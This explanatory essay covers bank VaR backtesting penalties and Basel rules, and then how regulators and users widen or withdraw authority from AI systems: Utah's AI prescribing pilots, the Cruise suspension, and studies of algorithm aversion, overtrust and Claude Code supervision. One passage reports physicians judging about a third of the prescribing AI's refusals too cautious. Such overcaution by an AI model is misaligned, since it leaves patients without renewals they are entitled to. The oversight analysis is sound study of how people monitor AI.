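### How large the penalty is

The capital requirement is, roughly, the model's measure of risk times a multiplier that depends on the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the current standard |
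|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow or amber | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow or amber | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow or amber | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow or amber | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow or amber | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current multipliers apply to a different risk measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days. In percentage terms, the penalties are almost the same as before.

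Each increase is meant to raise the requirement to what an accurate model would have produced. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. On a bell curve, the 99% VaR is about 1.13 times the 98% VaR, and 1.50 × 1.13 gives 1.70. The same calculation gives 1.99 for ten exceptions. The Committee also cites "fat tails" (extreme losses that are more common than a bell curve implies) to justify the size of the increases. But the increases are so close to the bell-curve figures that they include very little extra to cover fat tails.

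The multiplier alone doesn't make honesty pay. Suppose that a bank's true 99% VaR is €10 million, its results follow a bell curve, and its requirement is simply the multiplier times the VaR it states. Combining the Committee's probabilities with the current multipliers gives these averages:

| Coverage of the bank's model | Stated VaR | Average multiplier | Average requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
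| 99% | €10.0 million | 1.53 | €15.3 million |
| 98% | €8.8 million | 1.66 | €14.7 million |
| 97% | €8.1 million | 1.82 | €14.7 million |
| 95% | €7.1 million | 1.97 | €14.0 million |

The bank saves money by understating its risk, although the penalties cancel most of the saving. Larger understatements save more, because the multiplier can't rise by more than a third. Even with the highest multiplier, a bank that stated half its true VaR would cut its capital requirement by about a third. To deter this, supervisors have to be willing to stop the bank from using its model, which they may do in the red zone.

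### Permission for each trading desk

The original scheme judged a bank's model as a whole. The current standard adds a separate permission for each trading desk, a group of traders with its own strategy and accounts. The general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* require a model to have a proven track record of reasonable accuracy before a supervisor approves it, and the supervisor may also insist on a period of live testing. A unit separate from the one that built the model must validate it at least once a year, and the bank needs approval before changing it significantly.

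The bank chooses which desks to put forward, but it can't leave a desk out to get a lower requirement under the standard formula. If it leaves a desk out, it must wait at least a year before putting that desk forward.

After approval, a desk loses the use of its model if it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% VaR in twelve months, or more than 30 to its 97.5% VaR. The standard formula then sets the capital required for everything the desk holds. Both limits are 4.8 times the number of exceptions expected from an accurate model, so bad luck alone will almost never trigger them. But by the Committee's figures, a poor model whose 99% VaR covers the loss on only 95% of days also stays within the 99% limit about half the time.

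The looser limit makes sense for desks because the penalty is heavier and many desks are tested at once. If a desk lost its model after five exceptions, a bank with fifty desks, all using accurate models, could expect about five desks to lose theirs each year through bad luck. The bank-wide count still applies and can catch smaller errors that the desks share.

At least 10% of a bank's capital requirement for market risk has to come from desks that pass the tests. If the share falls below 10%, the bank can't use models for any desk, including those whose models work well.

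### Checking the model against the desk's own prices

Counting exceptions is a weak test of a model that leaves out some risks but overstates others. The current standard therefore adds a profit-and-loss attribution test. For each of the past 250 days, the bank compares the desk's hypothetical result with the result the risk model calculates for the same holdings and market movements. The two can differ because the risk model leaves out some sources of risk or uses simpler pricing formulas than the traders do.

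The test uses two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how similarly the two series rank the days from worst to best. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, at any level of profit or loss, between the shares of days at or below that level in the two series.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 | Keeps the model |
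| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | Keeps the model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | Standard formula |

A desk in the red zone can use its model again once it has returned to the green zone and met the limits on exceptions over the past twelve months. To show this, it has to keep running the model, in effect making shadow forecasts, while the standard formula sets its capital. An exception stays in the count for a year, so a desk with 13 exceptions in March can't get its model back before the following March, even if it fixes the fault in April.

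The attribution test can penalise a desk for hedging well. Suppose a desk's daily results have a standard deviation of €1 million, and the simplifications in its model add an independent error with a standard deviation of €50,000. The correlation is then above 0.99. If hedging reduces the standard deviation of the desk's results to €50,000, the same error lowers the Spearman correlation to about 0.69, which puts the desk in the red zone even though its model is no worse and the desk is much safer. ISDA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2024), a study by a trade association for the derivatives industry, reports that banks find the test particularly hard to pass for simple, well-hedged portfolios.

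### The rules in force in 2026

Canada and Japan had adopted the new standards by mid-2024. In early December 2026, the EU, the UK and the US still used the older bank-wide rules, with multipliers from 3 to 4.

The EU's new rules apply from January 1, 2027. Banks must follow the earlier framework until then, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date*. In June 2026, the European Commission adopted a delegated regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 that would make the attribution test a monitoring tool until the end of 2029. Desks that failed it could keep their models, but the limits on exceptions would still apply. The European Parliament and the Council had three months to object, which could be extended by three more, according to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. LexBlog reported in August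 that they were still examining the measure.

In the UK, most of the new rules also start on January 1, 2027, but those for models start a year later. Banks keep their existing model permissions until then, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). The regulator's consultation paper, *CP9/26* (PRA, 2026), proposes that failing the attribution test should have no automatic consequence for the first three years.

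US regulators proposed their version in March 2026. Desks would use a standard measure by default, and could use models only if they had prior approval and passed quarterly tests (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The Federal Reserve scheduled a vote on the final rules for December 10 (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

### Too cautious in calm years, too slow in crises

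The scheme penalizes a model for too many exceptions but not for too few. An accurate model has an 8.1% chance of a year without exceptions, so its chance of three such years in a row is only about 1 in 1,900. A bank with that record is almost certainly overstating its risk, but its model stays in the green zone.

*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien, found this kind of caution among six large US banks, using daily results from 1998 to 2000. Most of the banks' VaR figures were higher than 99% coverage required, but when losses did exceed them, the excess could be large. A simple statistical model that used only each bank's past trading results, and gave more weight to recent volatility, generally produced lower VaRs and predicted changes in volatility better than the banks' own models.

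In a 2014 study of large banks, O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń found that VaRs were very conservative before the financial crisis, but that exceptions became excessive and clustered once it began. Models based on recent volatility had fewer exceptions, and these didn't cluster. The PRA judges that capital requirements for market risk were too low to absorb the losses in the crisis. The Committee added requirements in July 2009 as a stopgap before redesigning the rules.

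A model can pass even if its VaR is wrong every day, because it can be calibrated over the year as a whole without distinguishing dangerous days from safe ones. Suppose a year has 200 calm days, when a bank's results have a standard deviation of €1 million, and 50 turbulent days, when it is €3 million. The correct 99% VaR is €2.3 million on calm days and €7.0 million on turbulent ones. A model that always states €4.9 million should average 2.5 exceptions a year, the right number for a 99% VaR, and will be in the green zone about 90% of the time. But its VaR is about twice as high as it should be on calm days and 30% too low on turbulent ones, when nearly all the exceptions occur.

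### Losses of different sizes

A loss €1 above the VaR and a loss €100 million above it each count as one exception. The 1996 framework tells supervisors to be more concerned about the second, but the size of a loss doesn't change the multiplier in the table. The current standard lets banks run other tests but doesn't require any that measure the size of losses.

*E-backtesting* (2022), by Qiuqi Wang, Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel, offers a test that does. It uses a skeptic's bet, as in other e-processes. The bank states both a VaR and an expected shortfall, for example at the 97.5% level. Each day, a bet of €1 pays

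(loss − VaR) ÷ (0.025 × (expected shortfall − VaR))

if the loss exceeds the VaR, and nothing otherwise. If the VaR is correct, the excess over it averages 0.025 × (true expected shortfall − VaR) per day, counting days without an exception as zero. The average payoff is therefore no more than €1 unless the bank has understated its expected shortfall.

Suppose the VaR is €10 million and the expected shortfall is €12 million. A loss of €11 million pays €20 for each euro bet, and a loss of €30 million pays €400. If the skeptic bets 1% of the stake each day, a day without an exception multiplies the stake by 0.99, an €11 million loss multiplies it by 1.19, and a €30 million loss multiplies it by 4.99. A stake that starts at €1 would pass the limit of 20 after two €30 million losses in a row or eighteen €11 million losses in a row. The bank-wide exception count would still be in the green zone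 after the two €30 million losses.

However, the result depends on a few extreme days, so an operator may learn little in a quiet year. A planner would also have to forecast how bad its failures are likely to be, not just how often they happen. For software changes, it might forecast the average loss from the worst 2.5%.

### Penalties that arrive in a crisis

When markets become turbulent, many banks have exceptions at once and their capital requirements rise. They may then sell assets to reduce their risk, which pushes prices down further and causes more losses. The extra requirement can also outlast the turmoil, since each exception counts for a year.

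The Committee anticipated part of this problem. The 1996 framework notes that a sudden change in markets can cause many exceptions for the same reason, and that these may deserve a different response from separate failures. Supervisors could require the bank to update its model quickly instead of imposing a penalty, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances. The current standard has a similar clause for trading desks.

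Regulators softened these penalties during the pandemic. In April 2020, the European Central Bank temporarily lowered the part of the multiplier that supervisors set at their discretion, to offset increases caused by exceptions. The PRA let banks offset such increases against another capital requirement. In June, the EU changed its law so that supervisors could disregard exceptions in 2020 and 2021 that didn't result from faults in a bank's model. The Basel Committee also postponed the new market risk standards by a year, to 2023.

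Such relief makes sense if the penalty is meant to make banks build better models, since penalising them all for a shock that no model could have predicted achieves little. But if the penalty is there to protect against unreliable forecasts, relief in a crisis removes that protection when the forecasts are at their worst. Even when every bank's model fails at once, the models may share a flaw, such as reacting too slowly to rising volatility. Banks that expect relief have less reason to fix such a flaw in advance.

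An operator with one planner can avoid part of the conflict, because restricting a single agent won't cause a market to fall. If a supplier's outage makes every agent's changes fail, the online shop can require approval for new changes until the outage ends, and ignore those failures when it later decides which agent to trust. But the record should still include them, since they show how the agents perform when something outside goes wrong. The case for relief is stronger if many companies depend on the same agent and would all lose it at once.

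### When approval isn't worth seeking

A test can also be so unpredictable that banks stop trying to pass it. In ISDA's 2024 study with the accounting firm EY, executives at 26 banks discussed their plans for the new rules. Banks that intended to keep using models expected them to cover 15% to 40% of their trading books, compared with an average of 85% under the older rules. One reason was that small differences, such as mismatched holiday calendars, might make a desk fail the attribution test and lose the use of its approved model.

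Banks have an interest in easier rules, and they gave other reasons, including the cost of data and a general capital floor that limits how much a good model can save. But the PRA also found that a "surprisingly small number" of firms planned to use models. The European Commission accepts that some desks fail the attribution test for reasons that may be unrelated to faults in their models.

ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that the US proposal would raise banks' capital requirements by about 89% if the standard formula applied to everything they trade, and by about 30% if they kept their current model approvals. Banks that lost every model would therefore need about 45% more capital than if they kept them, a heavier penalty than the largest multiplier. A bank that invests in a model risks losing what it spent to build it and facing a sudden jump in its capital requirement.

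A bank that uses the standard formula isn't necessarily less safe, since the formula usually requires more capital. But the formula is less sensitive to what a particular desk holds, and a bank that uses it has less reason to improve its own forecasts. The PRA has proposed capping the capital requirement from models at the level the standard formula would give, so that a bank wouldn't have to hold more capital because it used a model.

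The PRA plans to keep running the attribution test without automatic penalties so that it can collect results from real desks before setting the limits. The shop could introduce a new test for its agent the same way. For the first few months, the operator would record each time the test would have restricted the agent and investigate whether the agent was at fault. The test would begin to reduce the agent's authority only after that period.

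## How regulators and users have widened or withdrawn authority in practice

Bank regulators could calculate how often their exception limits would penalize an accurate model. Regulators of AI prescribing and driverless cars have had far fewer results and have set most of their limits by judgment. They also evaluate a system mainly by what it does and don't score its forecasts.

### Utah's staged prescribing

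Utah can suspend a state rule to let a company test an AI system the rule would block. An initial agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the state may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The first medical pilot was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Patients answer questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, and the AI then approves the renewal or passes the request to a physician. It can't start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

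Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, reduces physicians' involvement in three phases. Physicians first review every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, then review every renewal afterward, and finally review only a sample. Legion Health's pilot for psychiatric drugs has a similar structure.

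In October 2026 a third company, Nolla Health, announced a pilot in which an AI writes first prescriptions for acne, based on a questionnaire and a face scan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's stages.

| Pilot | Review before issue | Review of every case afterward | Later sample | Agreement with physicians needed to advance |
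|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients, by two physicians | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | 10% a month | At least 95% |

Nolla's first stage must also last at least four weeks, and its second at least eight. To advance, it needs written approval from the state and must have had no serious adverse events. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must also never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires the AI to block the prescription or refer the patient to a person.

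The office considers new prescriptions riskier than renewals, yet Nolla can advance with fewer cases and a lower agreement rate than Legion, possibly because Nolla is allowed to prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. The difference still suggests that the figures reflect negotiation and judgment more than a common standard of acceptable risk.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases can rule out

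If physicians found no errors in 100 prescriptions, the error rate would be below about 3% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If they found none in 500, the upper bound would be about 0.6%.

Nolla can advance with up to five disagreements in 100 cases, since the target is 95% agreement. If it has five, its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. The table shows how likely a system is to meet the 95% target over 100 independent cases.

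| True rate of agreement | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 97% | 92% |

The test is therefore fairly good at stopping a 90% system, but 38% of the time it also holds back a system that exactly meets the standard. That much caution is reasonable because the company can keep working under full review.

Meeting the target of no serious adverse events is much weaker evidence. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, so a lack of harm reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians. If the first 100 patients count toward the 500, only 400 will have received prescriptions that no physician approved in advance. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate could be 0.75%. Some harms may also appear only after the stage ends.

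Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage and 1% of them are faulty. A 10% sample would contain at least one of the ten faulty prescriptions in about two months out of three. Physicians also review every case with an escalation or a side effect, but a prescription that doesn't work may cause neither.

### Which agreement rate counts

In Doctronic's early results, the rate at which physicians agreed with the AI depends on how agreement is defined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians supported the renewal 97% of the time.

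Doctronic's agreement contains no numerical target, but the first figure would miss Nolla's 95% target and the second would meet it. The second physician's review could only raise the figure, because it covered the disputed cases and not the approved ones. A fairer procedure would also send a random sample of approved cases to a second physician.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these refusals and thought the rest were too cautious. Across renewals and refusals, the first physician agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. Disagreement over refusals is less worrying than disagreement over renewals, since an unnecessary referral usually does less harm than an unsafe renewal.

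Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The tuned version would need new evidence, particularly on requests the old version refused.

These figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. There was also no comparison group. The AI's result would look good if two physicians independently reviewing ordinary renewals agreed only 91% of the time, but poor if they agreed 99% of the time. The second physicians sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so some of the disagreement probably reflects differences between physicians.

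Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The AI could forecast, for example, the chance that a patient will report a new side effect within 90 days, and the company could score that forecast later. None of the pilots' published benchmarks includes such a forecast.

### What reverses a stage

In pilots such as Nolla's, the AI immediately stops issuing prescriptions by itself after a single severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach, however many clean cases came before. Physicians go back to reviewing every case, and the company must report the event within 24 hours.

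The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less clear about slow declines. A company that misses a benchmark can't advance, but a gradual fall in agreement isn't on the office's list of events that automatically restore full review. The office would have to notice the decline in the company's monthly reports and decide what to do. It can end its agreement with a company at any time and for any reason.

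Doctronic's agreement sets out a slower process. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may ask for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the ordinary law applies again. The office's separate agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's prescriptions, so Nolla has a financial reason to act before the state does.

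The first serious demand to withdraw authority came from physicians in April 2026, when 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) argued that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care.

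This is a good argument against suspending the first phase, but it doesn't address whether later phases will be safe. The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the staged design itself, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous.

The state tightened the pilot by removing two drugs from Doctronic's list, butalbital for headaches and flecainide for irregular heartbeat, and by changing the test for leaving the first phase. The test originally required 250 cases of any kind but now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. A record with allergy tablets therefore no longer counts toward authority over heart drugs.

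The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status update, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The AI had not yet issued prescriptions without prior approval, so the pilot had not tested whether the state would withdraw that authority in time.

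### The suspension of Cruise

California has withdrawn authority from a system that was already driving without a human. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

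On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown them the whole video.

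Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise had tried to play officials the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept them from seeing all of it. Cruise's staff had not told them about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

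The DMV judged the conduct of the car and the company but didn't score any forecasts. Cruise made a forecast when it recalled its software after the crash. It estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out a rate worse than one in 10 million miles would take about 30 million miles without such a crash. A regulator can't wait for that much evidence after somebody has been badly hurt, especially if it doubts the company's reports.

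Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver during the suspension. The DMV had used a milder restriction that August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. At the department's request, Cruise halved its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

In April 2025 the DMV published draft rules that spelled out such intermediate steps, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions. Since July 2026, a separate state law has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices could give the DMV a record of minor failures, so that it doesn't have to wait for a serious crash before acting.

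The October suspension had no fixed end date. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in California, so the case provides little evidence about how a company can regain its authority. A single suspension is also not enough to judge how well the DMV distinguishes safe fleets from unsafe ones.

### People who abandon a better algorithm

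Individual users also withdraw authority after failures, often too readily. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this in five experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). The tasks included forecasting how well business students had done and how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether to earn money from a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed, some made forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither.

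People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecasts. In the airline task, the human forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in people who made similar or larger mistakes.

This is a false alarm in the sense used for restriction rules. The participants reacted to the model's errors but gave too little weight to the alternative's errors. An online shop would make the same mistake if it restricted an agent after three failed changes without checking how often changes by its own engineers fail.

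People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let some participants adjust a model's forecasts of students' test scores. Slightly fewer than half chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. About two-thirds did when they could move each forecast by up to two percentiles, and raising the limit to ten made little difference. The participants who could make small changes also forecast better, because more of them relied on the model.

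Later studies suggest that aversion depends on the situation. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference from the 2015 results. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgment.

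In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion through Experience* (2021), Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues had participants predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. An algorithm was right 70% of the time, while the participants' own guesses were right slightly more than half the time. Those who got feedback after every round became more willing to use the algorithm. People may therefore be more likely to keep using a good planner if they regularly see how its results compare with the alternative than if they see only its failures.

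### People who trust a system too much

In other settings, people keep following a system after seeing it fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly on the way. Smoke and an alarm then simulated a fire, and all 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in. The participants had little time to think, and some may have assumed that a robot in a fire was there to guide them.

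Experts with more time can also defer too much to automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

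This matters for Utah's pilots, in which physicians review decisions that the AI has already made. If physicians tend to go along with the AI, the agreement rate will overstate how good it is. The state could measure this by hiding the AI's decision in a random tenth of cases until the physician has made their own. If agreement is much lower in those cases, reviewers are deferring to the AI.

### How users of coding agents change their habits

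*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, compares how users with different amounts of experience supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before actions such as editing a file or running a command, but users can choose to approve everything automatically.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
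| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users both approve more and interrupt more, which Anthropic attributes to a different way of supervising. A new user who checks every action beforehand has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent also stops to ask questions more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

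These users are widening the agent's authority as they gain experience, but without a stated threshold or a record of its forecasts. The comparison doesn't prove that experience caused the change, because people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting users in the experienced group. The figures also don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Stepping in afterward works if the agent makes a bad edit that the user can undo, but not if it deletes a database.

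Asking for approval every time isn't necessarily safer. In a later post on Claude Code's "auto mode", which uses a separate model to screen actions, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. Users may have accepted them because the actions were fine or because they had stopped reading the requests. The online shop could find out by having a second engineer review a random sample of approved actions, without knowing they had been approved, and count how many the first engineer should have refused.
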